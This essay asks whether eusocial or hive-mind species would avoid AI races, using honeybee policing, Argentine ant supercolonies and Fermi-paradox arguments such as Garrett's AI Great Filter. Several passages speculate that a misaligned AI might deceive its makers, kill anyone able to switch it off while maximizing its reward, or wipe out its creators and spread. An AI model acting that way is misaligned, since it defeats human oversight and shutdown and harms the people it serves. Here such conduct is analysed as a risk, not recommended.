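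Honeybees cooperate closely even though their queen mates with many males, which lowers the relatedness among her daughters to about 0.30 (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004, *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*). Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons, and 0.15 (half of 0.30) to another worker's sons. She would therefore do best genetically by laying the eggs herself, and second best if the queen laid them. Honeybee workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay, which is called worker policing. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks note that without it, egg-laying by workers can become a tragedy of the commons.

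Each honeybee worker thus has a reason to lay her own eggs and a reason to stop other workers from laying theirs. AI developers who want a rule that slows down everyone but themselves are in much the same position. The bees can enforce their rule because they all live in one hive and can find each other's eggs.

### Too many queens

A female honeybee larva also has an incentive to become a queen, because only a queen can head a new colony. But workers control which larvae become queens. They rear queens in large cells on special food, and a larva in an ordinary cell isn't fed enough to become one. Only about 0.02% of female honeybees become queens.

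Workers have much less control in *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees whose queens are no bigger than workers. Every larva develops in an identical sealed cell, with enough food to become a queen or a worker. Wenseleers and Ratnieks gathered records on four species and found that between 5.1% and 15.8% of the females became queens, far more than the colonies could use. Workers kill most of the surplus queens soon after they emerge. Each surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker and wastes the food used to raise her.

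Hamilton's rule predicts that larvae should be more restrained when their selfishness harms closer relatives. Surplus queens leave the colony with fewer workers to raise males. If the males are the queen's sons, they are the larva's brothers, with a relatedness of 0.25. If they are the sons of workers, they are her nephews, with a relatedness of 0.375. Losing eight males therefore counts as a loss of two in the first case and three in the second. The four species fit the prediction:

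| Species | Males that are workers' sons | Females that become queens |
|---|---|---|
| *M. beecheii* | None | 15.8% |
| *M. quadrifasciata* | A third to a half | 8.6% |
| *M. subnitida* | A third to a half | 7.1% |
| *M. favosa* | Nearly all | 5.1% |

Four species is a small sample. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, collected data on 21 *Melipona* species and found that 9.65% of females became queens on average, compared with 0.07% in bees whose workers control which females become queens. But their new estimates for *M. beecheii* and *M. favosa*, 11.2% and 7.8%, are closer together than the old ones, and the margins of error overlap. The evidence that worker control prevents surplus queens is therefore much stronger than the evidence that kinship does.

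Wenseleers and Ratnieks calculate that if honeybee larvae could choose whether to become queens, selection would favour 56% of them doing so. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that a *Melipona* colony could not produce any new swarms if 45% of its larvae became queens. Honeybees apparently avoid this outcome through coercion, and Wenseleers and Ratnieks suggest that most insect workers may be "oppressed rather than genuinely altruistic".

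Some insects evade their colony's control. *Genetic royal cheats in leaf-cutting ant societies* (Hughes and Boomsma, 2008) describes family lines of ants that produce more than their share of queens. A eusocial colony that built AI might therefore have factions. If a few workers could develop AI out of sight, as a *Melipona* bee larva develops in a sealed cell, the colony's usual policing might not stop them.

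### What competition does to a colony

In 2007, the biologists Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler published a model of how competition between colonies affects cooperation within them. According to its abstract, reproduced in Khan's *Group selection & the bugs*, each individual divides its energy between two tugs-of-war, one against rival colonies over resources and one against members of its own colony over shares of what the colony wins. Individuals put more effort into the struggle between colonies when members of their own colony are more closely related, when more colonies compete, and when those colonies are less related to one another. For a given number of colonies, they put less effort into it when colonies are larger.

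A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that *m* unrelated colonies, each with *n* members, compete for a fixed supply of food. Each colony's share depends on the energy its members put into the outside struggle, and each member's share of that depends on the energy she puts into the inside one. In equilibrium, the ratio of energy spent for the colony to energy spent against its other members is

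(1 − 1/*m*)(1 + *r*(*n* − 1)) / ((1 − *r*)(*n* − 1)).

For colonies of ten, this gives the following shares of energy spent for the colony:

| Competing colonies | Unrelated members | Relatedness 0.5 | Relatedness 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 38% | 63% |
| 10 | 9% | 52% | 76% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the assumption of a fixed food supply, under which a colony without rivals gains nothing by cooperating. Real colonies also cooperate to find more food and raise more young. But competition still increases cooperation, most strongly among relatives.

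Hölldobler told ASU News, in *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'*, that as a colony becomes better organized, its members also discriminate more against outsiders of their own species. This process can end in a superorganism, a group whose members' reproductive interests are so closely joined that selection acts mainly on the group. Eusociality therefore often shifts competition from individuals to colonies without ending it. An alien colony might be highly cooperative because it had spent millions of years fighting its neighbours.

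If the model is right, a colony that had beaten all its rivals and taken over a planet would face weaker selection for loyalty, and its unity could eventually fail. But selection takes many generations to change behaviour, so the colony might build AI long before then.

### The ant war near San Diego

The Argentine ant comes from the region around northern Argentina, where its colonies extend for between 50 metres and 6 kilometres, according to *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* (Angulo, Guénard and colleagues). People have accidentally carried it to every continent except Antarctica. *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (Moffett, 2012) describes a colony that extends for 1,000 kilometres in California and 6,000 kilometres in Europe, and also occupies parts of Australia, New Zealand and Japan. An ant moved from one of these places to another joins the local workforce after,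 at most, a brief inspection.

Such a society can grow so large because its members don't need to know one another. Chimpanzees and elephants recognize each member of their group, and Moffett reports that societies of this kind rarely have more than 100 members. Ants recognize a shared scent, which works as well for a billion members as for a hundred. The California part of the largest supercolony may contain a trillion ants.

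Ants in this supercolony live in peace across 1,000 kilometres, but near San Diego they fight along its borders with three others. Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues studied 16 places where supercolonies met and found sharp boundaries at all of them (*When supercolonies collide*, 2006). An ant that strays a few centimetres across is likely to die. Thomas collected dead ants every week from short stretches of border and estimated that fighting around one of the smaller supercolonies, at Lake Hodges, had killed at least 15 million workers in six months (reported in Seethaler, *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*, 2006). Moffett puts deaths in battles between two of the supercolonies at more than a million a month. Both figures are rough.

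The ants in a supercolony live in peace without any agreement. Its members probably descend from a few founders, so they are genetically similar and smell alike. They also arrived in places with no other Argentine ants to stop their spread. On another planet, a single colony might take over in the same way, by reaching new territory before any competitors.

Whether cooperation inside a supercolony fits Hamilton's rule depends on the population against which relatedness is measured. Angulo and colleagues report that the relatedness of ants in the same nest is not detectably different from zero, which makes their cooperation look like an exception to the rule. Two ants from one nest are genetically no more alike than two ants from distant parts of the same supercolony, but they are much more alike than either is to an enemy across the border. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations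 of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* recommends measuring relatedness against the local competitors. By that standard, the ants have good reason to fight neighbouring colonies together, but kinship does little to discourage cheating within the supercolony. For example, a nest could raise only queens and males and depend on the workers of other nests.

In *From inter-group conflict to inter-group cooperation*, Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson (2022) expect supercolonies to be unstable over evolutionary time for this reason. They also note that mass combat between colonies of the same species is fairly rare among social insects. Army ants avoid other colonies of their species. Honeypot ants line up along a border and posture, and the smaller colony may give way without a fight. Some termite colonies merge after a struggle in which one or more breeders usually die. Wood ants peacefully move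 food and workers between nests.

These exceptions show that rival colonies don't have to be at war, so intelligent ones might also find ways to avoid an AI race. But posturing works for honeypot ants because the number of ants a colony lines up shows how strong it is, and AI research might be much harder to judge from across a border.

### Clones and shared minds

A species with clones can still be divided, even though clones are as closely related as individuals can be. The sea anemone *Anthopleura elegantissima* lives on seaside rocks in colonies of genetically identical animals. Where two colonies meet, they attack each other with stinging tentacles. *Anemone Armies Battle to a Standoff* (UC Davis) describes the colonies as organized armies with warriors and scouts. The warriors have the same genes as the peaceful breeders in the middle of their colony (Schardt 2005, *Attack of the Clones*).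 A planet with several groups of intelligent clones might be no more united than one with several ant colonies.

A species consisting of a single clone would be different, but mutation could still divide it. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, which reproduces without sex, some lines lay more eggs than others and do little work. *Cancer*, the paper that reports this, also describes a clone of South African honeybee workers that has been invading other bees' colonies since 1990. The invaders lay eggs, which the hosts raise as their own.

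Intelligent clones would not necessarily care about each other as much as about themselves. Human identical twins have nearly the same genes, yet they can be jealous of each other. Hamilton's rule predicts that stronger loyalty would evolve if clones lived together for many generations, not that individuals would suddenly acquire it if a technological species began to clone itself.

Even loyal clones could disagree about facts. Two teams might want the same future but each believe its own AI was safer. Tan's saviour premium would then give both a reason to hurry, even if neither was selfish. But clones with a common goal would have no reason to hide their results, so they could compare evidence and stop the less safe project. Comparing evidence would help less if they shared blind spots, which they might.

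A single mind would not have to persuade anyone else. Nobody knows how such a mind would work, but whether it could cover a planet may depend on how its bodies communicate. A radio signal can travel halfway round a planet the size of Earth in about 0.07 seconds, which is faster than a person can react to a sound. If the bodies communicated by sound, a message would take about 16 hours to travel that distance, even if it could carry that far. Bodies that far apart would have to act separately in the meantime, much as separate minds do.

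A species whose bodies shared thoughts by sound or scent would probably begin as many local minds, each with its own memories and territory. They might merge once they had radio. On Earth, radio arrived little more than a century before the present AI race, so these minds might have little time to decide whether to merge before an AI race of their own began.

### Which of them would escape the race?

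The table applies the five premises to four planets. On the first, only one eusocial colony can build AI. The second has many such colonies, the third has a single species-wide clone, and the fourth has one mind.

| Premise | One colony | Many colonies | One clone | One mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can become powerful before it is safe | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology |
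| Several independent parties can build it | No, while policing works | Yes | Possibly, but with similar aims | No |
| Being first pays | Not without a rival | Yes | Little, if the clones are loyal | Not without a rival |
| Speed costs safety | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| No binding agreement is available in time | No, because workers can enforce rules | Possibly | Probably not | No agreement is needed |
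| **Would it escape the race?** | **Yes, while it stays united** | **Not by being eusocial** | **Probably** | **Yes** |

A single colony or a single mind avoids the race because, like a singleton, it has no competitor. Loyal clones avoid it mainly because nobody loses much when another team wins. All three could still build AI carelessly, because eusociality doesn't make AI any easier to align.

A species of many colonies could satisfy every premise, and it might race harder than humans. An adult ant can't normally move from one colony to another, and Moffett defines a superorganism by this kind of permanent membership. AI researchers, by contrast, often change employers and take ideas with them, and people have friends and relatives in rival countries. If no colony ever took in a stranger, discoveries would spread more slowly and a lead would last longer. Each colony would also know less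 about its rivals' work. In the race models, this would mean a larger gain from leading, higher enmity and lower visibility.

Colonies might also have an advantage in negotiations, because a colony whose workers reliably carried out its decisions could make a promise without worrying that some company or minister would break it. If there were only two or three colonies and they could inspect each other, they might pace AI development more easily than humans do. But they would be avoiding the race by agreement, which any other rivals could also do.

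### Would such species build AI at all?

Ant colonies manage traffic, protect public health, domesticate crops and wage war, according to Scientific American (2011). *Thelytokous Parthenogenesis in the Fungus-Gardening Ant Mycocepurus smithii* (Rabeling, Lino-Neto and colleagues, 2009) describes an ant whose queens produce cloned daughters without mating and whose sterile workers help grow fungus for food.

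Ants have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years without inventing farming tools. Their skills evolved by natural selection, which improves them only over many generations. Building AI requires individuals, or at least groups, that can experiment, learn from the results and teach what they have learned.

Eusociality might make that kind of intelligence less likely. If a colony can divide complicated work into simple tasks, its members may gain little from being clever. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates evolved their intelligence largely to deal with one another, because companions who may help or cheat are harder to predict than food. Workers with almost no private interests would have less need to outwit each other.

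There are also reasons to think that eusocial species could become technological. Naked mole-rats are eusocial mammals, so eusociality doesn't require a brain as tiny as an insect's. Moffett mentions naked mole-rat colonies of up to 295. A large colony could feed specialists who spent their lives on mathematics or metalwork. Its members would already be used to cooperating in large numbers, which humans had to learn before they could make computer chips.

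Competition between colonies could select for intelligence even if life within them did not. A colony that could predict an attack or invent a weapon would defeat one that could not. If intelligence usually evolved this way, the eusocial species that reached AI would tend to be those with the fiercest competition between colonies, since peaceful species would face less pressure to evolve intelligence. This is a guess, because the only technological species we know of is not eusocial.

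A 2026 blog essay, *The Eusocial Expansion Hypothesis*, argues by analogy with ants that intelligent colonies would keep expanding. Wealth tends to lower human birth rates, but an ant colony with plenty of food produces more queens. The essay adds that intelligent colonies could accept heavy losses because individual workers are expendable, and that a single queen could found a colony on another world. It provides no evidence about intelligent species.

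If the essay is right, one colony might not remain the only builder for long, because every queen who left would found another colony that made its own decisions. A colony that turned every surplus into more offspring would also never have enough, so Vallstrom's argument that rich societies gain little by taking more would not apply to it. But a willingness to lose members need not make a colony reckless about AI. It can survive losing 999 of the 1,000 queens it sends out because the original nest is safe, whereas a misaligned AI might destroy the nest too.

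### A mind that has never met another

A hive mind could develop AI slowly, but it might not understand why it should. This is also speculative. Humans learn early in life that others can want different things, hide what they want and pretend to be friendly, and people who worry about misaligned AI often imagine it doing the same. A mind that had always been alone on its planet might never have been lied to. It could regard an AI as a new part of itself and might not suspect that the AI had goals of its own.

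Some ants show how trust can leave a society open to intruders. Queens of the parasitic ant *Teleutomyrmex schneideri* produce no workers of their own. They enter another species' colony and trick its workers into raising their young, as *Hybridization enables the fixation of selfish queen genotypes in eusocial colonies* explains. *Multi-queen breeding is associated with the origin of inquiline social parasitism* discusses the idea that colonies that readily adopt extra queens give such parasites a way in. Ants accept whatever smells right, and a hive mind might accept an AI that had learned to produce the right signals, although a mind that could build AI should be much better than an ant at questioning them.

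A solitary mind would still have some experience of deceit and conflicting goals. It would probably have evolved among predators that hid and prey that played dead. Its bodies might get infections or cancers, which would grow inside them at its expense. It would also have long experience of making many bodies serve one purpose, and bodies that lost contact for a while might come back with plans of their own. That could teach it more about alignment than humans learn from running companies. Humans understand deceit well, but that hasn't stopped them from rushing to build AI.

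To use invented figures, suppose a divided species that understands the danger but races anyway has a 50% chance of destroying itself, while a hive mind has a 10% chance if it recognizes the danger, because it can wait, and a 90% chance if it does not. The hive mind is then safer only if it is more than 50% likely to recognize the danger. It could improve its chances by starting with AI too weak to do lasting harm. If one of these systems deceived it about something minor, it would learn, while it still had time to be careful, that another mind could lie to it.

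## What an apparently empty sky can tell us about races elsewhere

Hive minds and united planets remain hypothetical because astronomers have found no other civilization. For about 60 years they have looked for signs of technology elsewhere, such as radio signals, laser pulses and the waste heat of enormous structures. If AI races destroy nearly every civilization, that might be why these searches have found nothing.

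Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many of its planets are billions of years older than Earth, yet we see no inhabitants elsewhere. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch where everybody was. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argued that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is the step or steps that stop almost everything. Hanson listed nine steps, from a suitable star system through the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals to our present stage and the settlement of space.

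If the filter is behind us, we have already been lucky, but if it is ahead, civilizations like ours nearly always fail. Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless (*In the Great Silence there is Great Hope*, 2007). Fossils there, especially of something as complex as a trilobite, would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the hard one is still to come. He also points out that improbable steps could lie both behind and ahead of us, so we could be alone in the galaxy and still be in great danger.

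### Garrett's short-lived civilizations

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) places the filter in our near future. A civilization on several planets might survive an AI disaster on one of them and learn from it. But Garrett expects superintelligent AI within a few decades, and a self-sufficient settlement on another planet only after many decades or even centuries. If other civilizations develop in the same order, they will build superintelligent AI while still confined to one planet. Garrett concludes that they remain detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

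Garrett uses the Drake equation to estimate how many civilizations exist at once, multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. About one habitable planet forms in the galaxy every ten years. If we optimistically assume that one in ten produces a technological civilization, a new one appears every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy has only one or two at a time, and our searches would probably have missed any besides ours.

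In Garrett's argument, competition adds to the danger but isn't necessary for it. Garrett expects rival groups to turn AI into weapons, whose rapid decisions might escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Countries may also adopt AI for an advantage before they have made it safe, and some will be tempted to bend any rules they agree to. But Garrett also describes a superintelligent AI that kills its makers because they use energy and space it could put to other purposes, which could happen even in a civilization with a single developer.

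Other assumptions would fit the silence just as well. Garrett notes that biologists often think technological life is many orders of magnitude rarer than he assumes. If only one habitable planet in a million produced a civilization, the galaxy would still have only about one at a time, even if each lasted 10 million years. A civilization might also stop using radio without dying. *Blink and you'll miss it: How Technological Acceleration Shrinks SETI's Narrow Detection Window* (2025) links short detectability to fast technological change. If that is right, we can learn little about how long civilizations survive from how briefly they are detectable.

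### Almost no exceptions

Garrett's result is also sensitive to a few long-lived civilizations. If 99% of civilizations lasted 200 years and the other 1% stayed detectable for a million years, the average would be about 10,200 years, and the galaxy would have about 100 civilizations at a time instead of two.

The problem is worse if survivors spread. Suppose *N* civilizations have arisen close enough for us to notice any that survived, and each fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that none survives is *p* to the power *N*. The last column of the table gives the value of *p* at which this chance is 50%.

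| Civilizations | None survives if *p* is 1/3 | None survives if *p* is 99% | *p* needed for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | practically zero | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 99.99993% |

If Soares's guess of one-third is right, either very few civilizations have arisen near us or the survivors are hard to see. Garrett's figures require a much deadlier filter. One new civilization per century would have produced 50 million in our galaxy over the past 5 billion years. For an even chance that none survived and spread, each must have had no more than about a one in 72 million chance of surviving and spreading.

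A few united or eusocial civilizations could therefore undermine the idea that AI races explain the silence. Suppose there have been 1,000 civilizations, and 990 of them were divided, raced and died. The other ten were singletons or single colonies, each with an even chance of surviving AI. The chance that all ten also failed is about 0.1%. For races to explain the silence, such civilizations must be even rarer than in this example. If they are not rare but always fail for some other reason, that reason is part of the explanation. Gizmodo reports that astrobiologists call this the non-exclusivity problem, meaning that an explanation based on how societies behave fails if one of them behaves differently.

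Civilizations that don't race to build unsafe AI might survive but stay at home. Hanson expects a society to expand if it is competitive enough for its members to act on different views. His example is imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while competing peoples, including Europeans, kept exploring. A singleton could forbid all its members to settle space, and if Vallstrom is right about diminishing returns, a rich one might see little point in settling it. A divided civilization that survived its race would find it harder to keep all its members at home. Rivalry may therefore make a civilization less likely to survive, but easier for us to see if it does.

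#### A cause that all civilizations share

The calculation assumes that civilizations fail independently, like separate tosses of a coin. They might instead all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody can align a superintelligent AI, on any planet, and that every civilization dies trying. Otherwise, each has a one-third chance of failing. With 1,000 civilizations, the chance that none survives is now just over 10%, when it was practically zero before. In general, if *s* is the chance of a shared cause that kills everyone, the chance of silence is

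*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*<sup>*N*</sup>,

which never falls below *s*, however many civilizations there are.

The shared cause must still have almost no exceptions. If it killed only 99% of civilizations, the chance that it killed all 1,000 would again be 0.004%. An AI race is a weak candidate because the conditions for one may not hold on every world. A better candidate is that alignment is impossible, but that would kill a patient singleton that built superintelligent AI as surely as it would kill a group of reckless rivals. The silence would then be due to the technology, and racing would only have brought the end sooner.

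### If the AI outlives its makers

A misaligned AI that destroyed its makers might settle the galaxy itself. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is an older abbreviation for "unfriendly AI") bases this objection on Hanson's remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An empty sky is then evidence against expanding AIs as well as surviving civilizations. In the table, 100 civilizations with a 99% failure rate had a 37% chance of leaving no survivors. If one in ten of the AIs that killed them spread visibly, the chance of an empty sky would fall to 0.001%.

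Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel and might spread through the galaxy. His explanation therefore works only if the AI perishes or stays put after its makers die.

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, explains the silence by suggesting that the first life to achieve interstellar travel destroys all its potential competitors, probably without noticing, as builders might demolish an anthill. This could be a biological species or a single rogue AI. Berezin compares the problem to the tragedy of the commons, because one party that takes everything is enough to destroy the rest, and nobody can prevent such a party from appearing somewhere. If it had already appeared near us, we would not be here. He concludes that we must be the first, and predicts that we, or something we build, will do the same to everyone else.

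In Berezin's explanation, the first civilization to expand prevents later ones from arising, which is another way civilizations may not be independent. Restraint by 999 civilizations out of 1,000 would then make little difference. But the one that expands need not have been in a race, because a united species that liked to travel would have the same effect. Berezin also doesn't explain why nobody expanded earlier. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that if expanding civilizations were common, most civilizations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the universe's history. Berezin's explanation therefore seems to work only if civilizations are already fairly rare.

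#### Machines that stay at home

Rees and Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not expand because it need not follow the laws of evolution. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to be so unambitious afterwards. But an AI that wanted only to keep its own reward signal at maximum might kill anyone who could switch it off and then need little more than a power supply. To explain an apparently empty sky, though, almost every AI would have to be like this.

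*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar point against a writer named Popov, who thinks rational machines would not share the human desire for prestige that drives expansion. Rational behavior depends on the goal, and an AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or study living planets would have reason to send probes. Such probes might be too quiet for us to notice, in which case an empty sky rules out only expansion that we could detect.

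Dougan (2026) writes in *The Great Filter hypothesis* that machines may never become conscious and may remain tools that stop working when their makers die out. Dougan expects the makers to die out through falling populations. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, any more than a virus does.

A powerful AI might also keep its makers alive but forbid them to expand. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that this is the most likely reason the sky looks empty, and concludes that AI is unlikely to leave people free. It reaches this conclusion by giving little weight to the possibility that we are the first. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks the most likely explanation is that the galaxy has no other advanced civilizations.

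#### Machines that die too

A reader of *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* replied that groups of AIs might destroy themselves by fighting one another. The nuclear war in Garrett's scenario could likewise destroy both the makers and their machines. Competition matters most in these versions of the argument. They also answer the visibility objection, because nothing survives to spread.

However, the destruction would have to be permanent. Bostrom notes that a collapse lasting a few thousand years would hardly matter on planets billions of years older than ours. A civilization there could have collapsed a thousand times and still reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

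The disaster would also have to come early. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after a civilization has developed self-replicating probes, since the probes could carry on without the civilization. The probes would need AI to work, so the civilization would have to build AI capable of destroying everything, including itself, before using AI to launch a single successful probe.

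#### Too fast or too far away to see

We might not see an expanding civilization until it was almost here. If one set out from 10,000 light years away at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure. At half the speed of light, we would have 10,000 years to notice it.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, build this effect into a model of "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. They fit the model to when humans appeared, the number of very unlikely steps in the history of life on Earth, and the absence of loud civilizations from our sky. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe but are so far apart that we might not meet one for 200 million to 2 billion years. If we were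 close enough to see one, it would probably have reached us already.

The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. If each has some chance of becoming loud, a galaxy can have many quiet ones only if there are also many loud ones or the chance is very small. With middle estimates, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every loud one before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one in our galaxy now, the ratio must be more than 10 million if quiet civilizations last a million years. The ratio rises as their lifetimes fall, so with Garrett's 200 years it must be more than 50 billion.

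### Races, rare life or ordinary bad luck?

Civilizations could be short-lived without facing any single great danger. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the filter may be just the statistics of survival in a dangerous universe. If a civilization had a 10% chance of dying in every thousand years, from all causes combined, it would have a 0.003% chance of lasting 100,000 years, which is roughly the minimum time Berezin gives for filling the galaxy. War, disease, asteroids and AI could each contribute a little to that risk, and the sky would look the same as if AI were the only cause.

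*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) calculates how an empty sky should change our estimate of *q*, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to spread across the universe. It uses the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all possible observers. This favours a low *q*, because if few civilizations expand, more empty space is left in which others like ours can arise. Under this assumption, someone who initially thought *q* equally likely to be 50% or 0.5% should become 99% confident of the lower figure.

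That shift comes before any search of the sky for expanding civilizations. If a search then finds none, the estimate of *q* does not change. Our chance of seeing one depends on *q* multiplied by the rate at which civilizations like ours arise, and Olson and Ord treat that rate as uncertain over about 110 orders of magnitude. A lower rate can therefore explain an empty sky without any change to *q*. Without the self-indication assumption, the estimate still barely changes. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, an empty sky is only about 2% more probable when *q* is 0.5% than when it is 50%, because most of the possible rates would leave it empty in either case.

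Olson and Ord also split *q* into the chances of passing each of several dangers that every civilization must face. The self-indication assumption lowers each of these chances by the same rule, so it gives no reason to single out AI, let alone races to build it. Racing could make war, engineered diseases and misaligned AI all more likely, so it isn't a separate danger in such a list.

We would learn more from the silence if we knew that civilizations were common. We could then conclude that few of them expand or are replaced by AIs that do. But we still could not tell whether the others had raced, failed at an impossible technical problem or settled contentedly at home. In *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, one person argues that if AI were the filter, we would see what it had built, and another replies that the absence of visitors can just as easily be used to argue that AI is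 dangerous. Finding Bostrom's trilobite would make a filter ahead of us more likely, but it would not help us decide whether that filter was a race.
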